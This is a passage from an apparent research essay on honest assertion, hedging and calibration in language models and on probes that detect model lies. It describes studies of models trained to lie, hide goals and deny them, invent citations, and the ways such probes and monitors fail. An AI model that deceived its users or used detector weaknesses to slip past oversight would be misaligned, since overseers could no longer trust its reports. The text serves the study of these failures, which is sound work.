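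| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. It isn't Lima. | Paris | recalled |

No model would recall Tokyo as the capital of France, so the first two answers must depend on the document, and both documents name the same cities. After the answer, the experimenter would ask whether the document had stated it or the model had worked it out. If transplanting the cached question and answer between these two runs changed the reply, the cache would hold a trace of inference as well as of reading. The experimenter could also have the model choose between "It is Tokyo" and "It must be Tokyo". English speakers use "must" here only when they have inferred the answer, so if the model used the trace as speakers use their evidence, the transplant should change which sentence it chooses but not how sure it is of Tokyo.

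## What honest and calibrated assertion asks of a model

A model that answers "It is Tokyo" mentions neither its confidence nor its source. Whether it may leave them out depends on what a speaker needs before asserting something plainly, a requirement philosophers call a *norm of assertion*. They proposed these norms for people, but each one implies what a model would have to keep track of to follow it.

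### Knowledge, justification and confidence

Williamson (2000) argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that one must not assert a claim unless one knows it. His main example is a lottery whose result nobody has announced yet. Someone who knows only that there were a great many tickets tells the holder of one, "Your ticket did not win." The holder can fairly resent this on learning that the speaker relied only on the number of tickets, however many there were. "Your ticket is almost certain not to have won" would have been acceptable.

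Williamson considers whether a simple rule against false assertions could explain the resentment. The rule could explain it only if asserting a falsehood were so bad that even a one-in-a-million risk of doing so was too much. But it is still wrong to make the statement when the result is due in minutes and the holder hardly cares about it.

If Williamson is right, a high probability isn't enough for a plain statement. Compare two claims:

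| Claim | Grounds | Probability | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your ticket lost | one winner among a million tickets | 0.999999 | improper |
| The home team won | a newspaper that misprints one result in 10,000 | 0.9999 | fine |

Any threshold low enough to allow the claim about the match also allows the one about the ticket. A model that followed the knowledge norm would therefore need to represent the kind of evidence it has as well as its strength, and a single scale of plausibility can't represent both.

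The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion collects objections to this norm, many of which hold that it is too strict. Suppose you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just stolen it. You have broken the norm, yet what you said seems appropriate. A model is in a similar position when it names as current a minister who resigned after its training ended, provided it had no reason to suspect a change. Defenders reply that such speakers break the norm but don't deserve blame. Critics answer that if reasonable belief is enough to escape blame, the norm should require only reasonable belief.

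Under a *justification norm*, a speaker should assert only what the evidence supports. Jennifer Lackey defends such a norm with the case of a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence favours it. Her assertion is proper even though she doesn't believe it. A model following this norm would have to represent where the evidence points, even if its own unaided answer would differ. Some versions would also require it to consider what is at stake. A hazy memory that a frozen curry contains no cheese justifies saying so to a guest who dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy.

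A norm based on confidence seems less demanding. On one influential view, a claim's assertability depends on its probability, so a model would need only a probability and a cut-off. The certainty norm, the strictest relative of this view, is more complicated. Vollet argues in *Certainty and Assertion* that a speaker must have evidence that makes the claim certain, not just feel certain, and that how much evidence this takes varies with context. At the other extreme, some philosophers argue that people may sometimes assert claims they think are probably false.

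Experiments on ordinary speakers first favoured the stricter norms. In 2013 John Turri asked people about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex. Most answered that she should not tell a guest she owns one. Later studies asked instead whether the statement was permissible or appropriate, and most people accepted it. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to "should", which can mean what would serve Maria's aims or what the rules allow. When they asked explicitly about the rules, people's answers overwhelmingly fitted a justification norm. The newer studies are more convincing because they remove this ambiguity, though the encyclopedia leaves the question open.

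### What a hedge commits a speaker to

These norms cover plain statements, and a hedge changes what the speaker has to have. Benton and van Elswyk sort hedges into those that report a weak attitude, such as "I suspect", and those that point to weak evidence, such as "reportedly" and "perhaps". To find out what a hedge backs away from, they add a second clause:

- Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did. (fine)
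- Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did. (odd)

Speakers who know something have no reason to hedge, so those who hedge seem to stop short of claiming to know. Benton and van Elswyk suggest that speakers bear more responsibility the stronger the position they present themselves as having, such as guessing, thinking or knowing.

Hedged sentences create a puzzle for the knowledge norm. Someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" doesn't know that she left, but has done nothing wrong. One solution is to treat the hedged sentence as a different act, a guess, with a lower standard. Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*. Benton and van Elswyk object that this solution may require as many kinds of act as there are positions a speaker can be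 in.

On any of these views, a hedge can misrepresent the speaker too. A model that is certain Riga is in Latvia but writes "I'm not sure, but I think it's Latvia" understates its confidence. "Reportedly" is misleading if there was no report. Some apparent hedges are plain claims. If someone asks who *probably* left the party, "Jane probably left" asserts a probability, and the speaker needs good grounds for that probability.

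### Four demands on one set of answers

People who want a model to be honest about what it knows may be asking for any of four things:

- **Truth:** the claim is true.
- **Calibration:** confidence matches accuracy.
- **Faithfulness:** the wording conveys the confidence the model has internally.
- **Sourcing:** if the model names a source, the answer really came from it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its internal confidence is 90 per cent, and it gets 45 right. On the other 50 its confidence is 30 per cent, and it gets 15 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, and 60 of its answers are true. Suppose also that listeners hear a plain statement as 100 per cent confidence, "I think" as 60, "very likely" as 90 and "possibly" as 30. The model could word the same answers in three ways:

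| Wording | True answers | Gap between confidence heard and accuracy (points) | Average gap between confidence heard and internal confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement every time | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| "I think" every time | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| "Very likely" or "possibly", as appropriate | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always writes "I think" is calibrated in its words, since listeners take the phrase to mean 60 per cent confidence and 60 per cent of its answers are right. But it is unfaithful in every answer, because the confidence it expresses differs from its internal confidence by 30 points. Its hedges also can't help anyone choose which answers to check. They have an AUROC of 0.5 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, compared with 0.81 for the model's internal confidence.

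Conversely, a model could be 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, write "very likely" each time and get only 60 right. Its words would match its confidence, but that confidence would be 30 percentage points too high. A model can also misstate its sources. If the model in the last row of the table added "according to the encyclopedia" to answers it recalled from training, the answers would be as accurate as before, but the source would be wrong every time. A listener who trusts encyclopedias might then be more confident in an answer marked "possibly" than the model is.

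### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the third demand into a score. For an answer containing *n* claims, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,d_i - c_i\,\right|.$$

Here $d_i$ is the claim's *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would give it from its wording alone. The model's confidence $c_i$ is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Another model, Gemini Ultra, judged both. In the table above, the three wordings would score 0.6, 0.7 and 1.

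A model that is usually confident could score well by always sounding confident. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and gave each group equal weight. They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on questions about obscure subjects. These models are old, but in 2026 Yona and two other colleagues still put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

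A faithfulness score of 0.5 is meant to indicate a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not for one that hedges every answer equally. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every answer sounds 50 per cent sure, the average gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75, higher than any model in the 2024 study achieved. Some of Gemini Ultra's improvement could therefore have come from hedging more often, whether or not it hedged the answers it was less confident in. The plots in the 2024 paper also suggest this, since decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in the best cases. A faithfulness score is safer to interpret alongside that correlation.

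### Faithful uncertainty or a signal for truth

If a model had an internal signal that reliably separated its true answers from its false ones, it could withhold the false ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of obscure facts. They report that confidence measures usually reach AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model with well-calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25 per cent of questions wrong. To reduce its errors to 5 per cent by declining to answer, it has to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is about 28 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or higher.

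One proposal is to redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error. Suppose a model holds a set of answers with 60 per cent confidence, and 60 per cent of them are right. If it declines to give any of them, readers lose the right answers, and if it states them all plainly, it misleads readers about the wrong ones. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns readers that some may be wrong. To hedge this way, the model only needs to detect its own confidence and put it into words, without knowing which answers are right. The standard is therefore whether its wording matches its internal confidence.

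Yona, Geva and Matias answer three objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Work on uncertainty will draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. | The two are complementary. Only more knowledge can fix errors that a model makes with real confidence. |
| Users prefer decisive answers. | The proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything. |
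| Models do represent truth, and better probes will find it. | The search is worthwhile, but it assumes a representation that works for every obscure fact. Usable signals of confidence already exist. |

The reply about probes fits the evidence, because truth directions often transfer poorly to new kinds of task. The reply about users is weaker. It limits how much hedging people would have to put up with, but a company whose customers reward confident answers would still have a reason to train its model to give them.

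Faithfulness is also a modest goal, because on this account "I am confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Someone asking about a medicine wants to know whether the answer is true, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Measured confidence also depends on how the experimenter samples. If the software always picks the most likely next token, the answers will normally be identical and measured confidence will be 100 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Faithful wording therefore helps a listener only to the extent that the model's internal confidence is calibrated.

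Yona, Geva and Matias also warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Ordinary training examples might encourage this, because they are fixed in advance while the facts the model has learned keep changing. If an example teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about a fact it has already learned, it trains the model to misreport what it has learned. The right words also depend on why the model is uncertain, since "It depends what you mean" suits an ambiguous question and "I don't recall" suits a gap in knowledge.

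### How listeners hear hedges

Faithfulness also depends on the listener, who judges how decisive the words are. Terranova and colleagues collected ratings from native speakers of seven languages and found that the average gap between a listener's lower and upper limits for an expression was 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. A ten-point mismatch between a model's words and its confidence can therefore fall within the range that a single listener considers accurate.

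Listeners may also differ from each other more than these ratings suggest. Terranova and colleagues excluded six of 70 participants for failing attention checks, for example by saying that a highly certain expression could mean less than 40 per cent. This check sensibly removes careless answers, but it would also remove anyone who really understands the expression that way.

A 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues, suggests that expressing uncertainty in plain language can make people rely less on a model's wrong answers. Other research, cited by Terranova and colleagues, found that users may still overestimate how confident a hedging model is. A model whose words are faithful by an average reader's standards could therefore still leave many people trusting it too much.

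### Rhetoric that outruns the evidence

Readers also judge confidence by style. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) contrasts a cautious sentence about sleep loss and memory with one that lists damage to attention, memory and the whole brain and calls the consequences profound. The second sentence sounds far better supported than it is. To measure this pattern, the paper compares 75 essays by expert writers, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

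The models used groups of three parallel phrases 7.1 times per essay, compared with 3.7 for the experts. Bakhshi uses the term *performed hesitancy* for wording that sounds uncertain without pointing to any evidence or limit. The models used it 0.114 times per sentence, about twice the rate of experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). They also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with 3 per cent for the experts.

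The study's main score combines these counts:

$$\delta = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_p}{\varepsilon_g + 1}$$

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, $\varepsilon_p$ the amount of performed hesitancy and $\varepsilon_g$ the amount of genuine marking, such as "might" or a mention of evidence. The average was 0.017 for models and 0.009 for experts. But genuine marking hardly affects the score. Doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 per sentence lowers δ by only 17 per cent, because of the 1 in the denominator. The formula also doesn't include the strength of the evidence for a claim, so the study shows a difference in style but doesn't show that the models claim more than their evidence supports.

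The instructions may explain part of that difference. Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human writers had written for magazines and websites. Bakhshi suspects that these instructions reduced performed hesitancy, but the request to discuss uncertainty could just as easily have increased it. A language model also did the labelling, without a full check against human judges. Still, the study identifies a gap in measures of faithfulness that look only for hedges, because a model could add "perhaps" to a sentence that otherwise presents the matter as settled.

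### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so they don't forbid playing a role or arguing an assigned side. A 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, told models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. This resembles the context-sensitive justification norms, under which a claim about a curry's ingredients needs stronger justification when a guest has an allergy.

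The first Model Spec, from 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To see what such a ranking would reward, suppose these outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3 points. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are

$$\text{plain: } 5p - 3 \qquad \text{hedged: } 2p - 1 \qquad \text{no answer: } 0.$$

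A plain answer scores best when *p* is above two thirds, a hedged one between one half and two thirds, and silence below one half. The model with 100 questions would score 0 by stating everything plainly and 20 by hedging everything. It would score 75 by stating the 50 answers it holds with 90 per cent confidence and withholding the rest. This scoring therefore rewards a model for distinguishing its strong answers from its weak ones, but not for offering the weak ones as guesses, as Yona, Geva and Matias would prefer. A right answer also earns the same points whether the source named for it is real or invented.

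## What this means for lie detection

An invented source can mislead a listener even when the answer is right, so detecting only false answers will miss some dishonest ones. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models usually define lying as asserting what one believes to be false. By that definition, a neighbour who tells you the water is off is lying if they have just watched an engineer turn it on, but only mistaken if they missed the engineer's visit.

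The main dispute is whether a liar must also intend to deceive. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that some definitions require this, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that everyday usage typically does too. If a landlord tells a tenant standing at a running tap that the water is off, the landlord can't expect to be believed, so the statement is a lie only on a definition that leaves out intent. With such a definition, researchers don't have to show that a model has intentions. But it may count a model as lying when it says something false at the user's request, which deceives nobody.

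Researchers also disagree about whether a lie has to be false. Cooney and colleagues require a false statement, but Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false even if they happen to be true. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" for any falsehood, which would include honest mistakes like that of the neighbour who missed the engineer.

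Deception is a wider category than lying, and none of the three definitions below requires a false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. For AI systems, whose intentions are in doubt, Berger cites an alternative: behaviour that causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) still requires a deliberate attempt, but counts concealing information as well as fabricating it.

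### Misleading without a false claim

Berger's example is the court case Bronston v. United States. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

Speakers can also mislead through the confidence they express or the source they name. Suppose a tenant asks the landlord whether the water is off:

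| Landlord's answer | What the landlord knows | What misleads the tenant | Internal signal that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's off. | The main is open. | the claim | the landlord represents the claim as false |
| It's off. | One tap is dry, so it's about 60 per cent likely. | the confident wording | internal confidence is lower than the wording suggests |
| It might be off. | The landlord closed the main. | the hedge | internal confidence is higher than the wording suggests |
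| The neighbour says it's off. | The landlord closed the main, and the neighbour said nothing. | the source | a trace of how the landlord knows |
| An engineer came to close the main. | The engineer left without closing it. | the implication | what the landlord expects the tenant to conclude |

A probe that measures only whether "the water is off" is true would not flag the hedge or the invented report, because the water is off. The report also contains the false claim that the neighbour said so, which a probe could detect by scoring that part of the sentence separately. This wouldn't work for the hedge, because "it might be off" is true, though much weaker than what the landlord knows.

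### What a truth probe catches and misses

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. The title overstates the result. A model that reads a false sentence isn't asserting it, so a classifier trained on such sentences learns to detect falsehood, not lying. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, showed that even detecting falsehood was unreliable when the statements contained "not".

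A truth probe can also flag a statement as false when the model hasn't lied. The model may guess a date and represent the sentence as false only after writing it. It may also write false sentences without asserting them, as when it writes a story in which people breathe underwater or quotes a politician's false claim to correct it.

Berger tested the opposite problem, misleading answers that aren't false. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer. For example, a model could mislead someone who asks what hippos eat by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times, but Mistral 7B only 22 times. Berger then ran truth probes on all the answers. The ranges below cover the three models:

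| Probe trained on | Lies flagged (%) | Misleading answers flagged (%) | Honest answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| single statements | 79–84 | 47–57 | 18–28 |
| questions with answers | 65–84 | 64–83 | 5–19 |

Training the probes on questions with answers helped, but they may have learned to detect irrelevance rather than deception. A probe that detects irrelevance could flag the remark about predators because it doesn't answer the question. It might also flag a model that openly changes the subject, and it might miss "It might be off", which does answer the question.

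### Probes trained on deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deception more directly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The experimenter puts the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, then trains a linear probe to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model received. The probe's input leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so it might stop at "The blue whale is the", before either "largest" or "smallest" appears.

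The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting when a model conceals insider trading. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code didn't set the alarm threshold as the paper described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive role-play answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, down from 96 per cent.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on ten other sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689, and it scored only 0.374 on a set in which models under pressure contradict facts they have learned. Training the probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697. Choosing the best type of instruction for each set raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose, which inflates the figure. The best single instruction that they chose beforehand improved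 the average by only 0.032.

The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, while changing the factual statements explained only 2.5 per cent. But these shares also depend on how much the researchers varied the instructions and the statements. The instructions covered deception ranging from white lies to forgery, while the training statements varied in topic and structure but were all statements of fact.

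The original probe also flagged harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite a similar result from Levy's 2024 study, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, in which a related detector seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. In another test, the original probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the truth may have looked deceptive because the role called for a lie.

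### Lies of other kinds

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains several kinds of lies told by open-weight models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four parts of that collection, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives AUROCs for two probes. The first is an ordinary linear probe about two thirds of the way through the model. The second uses the model's state after a follow-up question, and was trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

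| What the model lies about | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| what it is, such as an AI or a human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The ordinary probe tended to rank lies about identity correctly and lies about hazardous knowledge backwards, and the backwards ranking was slightly more consistent. The last column shows that the model's hidden states separate lies from honest answers within each part. It doesn't show that a single signal for lying exists, because a probe trained on one collection can use any difference between the lies and the honest answers in that collection.

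The labels may be partly at fault. A model that changes its answer under pressure may have been unsure from the start. When Cooney and colleagues checked Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions, another model disputed the answer key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers. A wrong key doesn't prove a label is wrong, since the label also depends on how Llama answered without pressure. But the difference suggests Llama changed its answers more readily on doubtful questions.

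To get clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One had learned that the user was female. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies told under instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained lies.

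A badly placed threshold explains part of that drop. On the trained lies, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design still had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. It ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold barely separated the two. A judge that did read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

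Detectors that read only text have similar trouble with new kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

The strongest evidence for probes comes from the October 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, most of which contain the evidence needed to label them, such as a tool result that differs from what the assistant tells the user. They then tested the probes on denials that nobody could judge from the words alone, because two models could deny having the same hidden goal and only one be lying. On eight models trained to hide a goal, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for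 the last. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, and earlier probes did badly on these models, so more varied training data seems to help.

Much of this signal was available without reading hidden states. The probes worked by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and scoring the possible replies. Comparing the model's own probabilities for those replies gave a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probes.

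### The truth and the answer a context calls for

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe's AUROC can fall far below 0.5 because of how researchers trained the probe. An AUROC that low therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally that number and tell a rival the other one.

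| Listener | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true number always equals the answer the game calls for, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe is reading. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two are always opposite. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison that goes into an AUROC, so the same probe's two scores on conversations with rivals must satisfy

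$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{called-for answer}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the lie the model was trained to tell. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same hidden states, so the true number could still be decoded from them.

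However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including some conversations with rivals that were labelled with the true number. The prompt also states the number, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. Information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect behaviour either. Within the tested range, steering along the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could again recover the number, but no model reliably lied to rivals in that version.

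Testing a probe on additional honest conversations doesn't solve the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained on conversations with allies under different system prompts were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same set of cases with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Ordinary training data can cause similar confusion when the true answer is also the one that follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated truth from instruction-following by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and scoring the true answer "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false answer "[11]", which follows it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests.

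### Role-play and belief

When a model plays someone who believes something false, it isn't obvious whose beliefs a lie detector should use. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 historical characters and false statements that each character would have accepted. For example, Darwin's contemporaries believed that an invisible substance, the aether, carries light. The researchers' truth scale sets the average score of false statements at 0 and the average score of true statements at 1.

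The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that can appear after training on narrow examples of harmful behaviour.

| Further training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged (%) | Reasons from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| a written description of the character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
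| emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Training on examples changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's scores. How much this result differs from emergent misalignment is less certain, because those tests used different statements, including endorsements of people who committed atrocities. Training on a written description made the model defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but moved the probe's score less than half as far. How often a model defends a claim is therefore weak evidence about how it represents that claim.

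The probes scored each statement as something a user had written, but scoring it as the model's own reply made little difference. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and behaviour together, and they accept that the probes might track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model's default assistant would say. A model that plays an ancient astronomer and says that the Sun orbits the Earth is then lying, even if the user asked for the role. They argue that the false content can do the same harm whatever the reason for it. That makes sense for a monitor that looks for misinformation, but such a monitor would flag some fiction by design.

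They tested this definition on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs and from the same models answering as assistants. When the true and false answers followed different system prompts, a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Placing both answers after the same character's prompt removed that shortcut. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for a probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design, and from 0.901 to 0.328 for Cooney and colleagues' probe, which uses the question "Did you lie?"

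A new probe scored 0.976 with the shared prompt. Its training data included cases where the system prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer wasn't always the obedient one. But removing the known confounds may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the team's three tests for confounds, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

If a detector follows the character's beliefs, questioning a model in one role could miss a goal that it has only in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny this goal, while behaving normally towards users of a free version. Their probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. They suggest that the character the free users meet may "believe"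 that it has no hidden goal.

### Combining truth, confidence and source

The landlord's misleading answers leave different signals, so a detector could read a model's internal representations of truth, confidence and source together and compare them with its wording. It would flag a model that hedged a claim it held with high confidence, or that gave a neighbour as its source when its cached trace pointed to a document. The directions for verbal uncertainty and the traces of where answers come from are possible starting points.

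The objection is that none of these signals transfers reliably. Truth directions often fail on new kinds of task, the direction for verbal uncertainty may partly track how hard a question is, and the source traces come from four models answering simple factual questions. Combining unreliable detectors can also multiply false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 5 per cent of honest answers, and any one of them can raise an alarm, the share of honest answers flagged is

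$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%.$$

Requiring all three to agree wouldn't work, because a misleading hedge may disturb only confidence and an invented report only source.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 73 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of honest answers would find 73 lies and raise 999 false alarms.

The best reply to the objection is that the signals may transfer better with more varied training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect AI agents secretly pursuing a second task, performance kept improving as they added transcripts, up to the full training set. Researchers could extend the same method to hedges and sources. A transcript might contain a tool's report that the water main is closed, followed by the assistant telling the user that the water might be off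 or that the neighbour says it is off. Researchers could tell from the transcript that the wording is misleading, without working out the model's beliefs separately. The training data would also need transcripts in which "might" and "the neighbour says" are accurate, or the probe could learn to flag the words themselves.

Existing tests only come close to this. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading truths, and Berger includes misleading answers but doesn't vary how sure the speaker is or where the information came from. One of the models from Cooney and colleagues invents academic citations, which is false sourcing, but their test measures whether the model admits to doing so, not whether a detector can spot an invented citation. Moustafa and colleagues included exaggerations and omissions in their training data, and found that the kinds of lies in that data substantially affected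 what the probes detected.

Results from models not trained to evade detectors may also not hold for models that have learned to evade them. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using detectors as one of several auditing tools and using them to support a claim such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal". A combined detector could be useful for the first purpose even with many false alarms, as long as someone checks the answers it flags. The second purpose would require evidence that the detector rarely misses kinds of lies it was not trained on, and the drop in performance from instructed to trained lies suggests that current detectors are far from that reliable.
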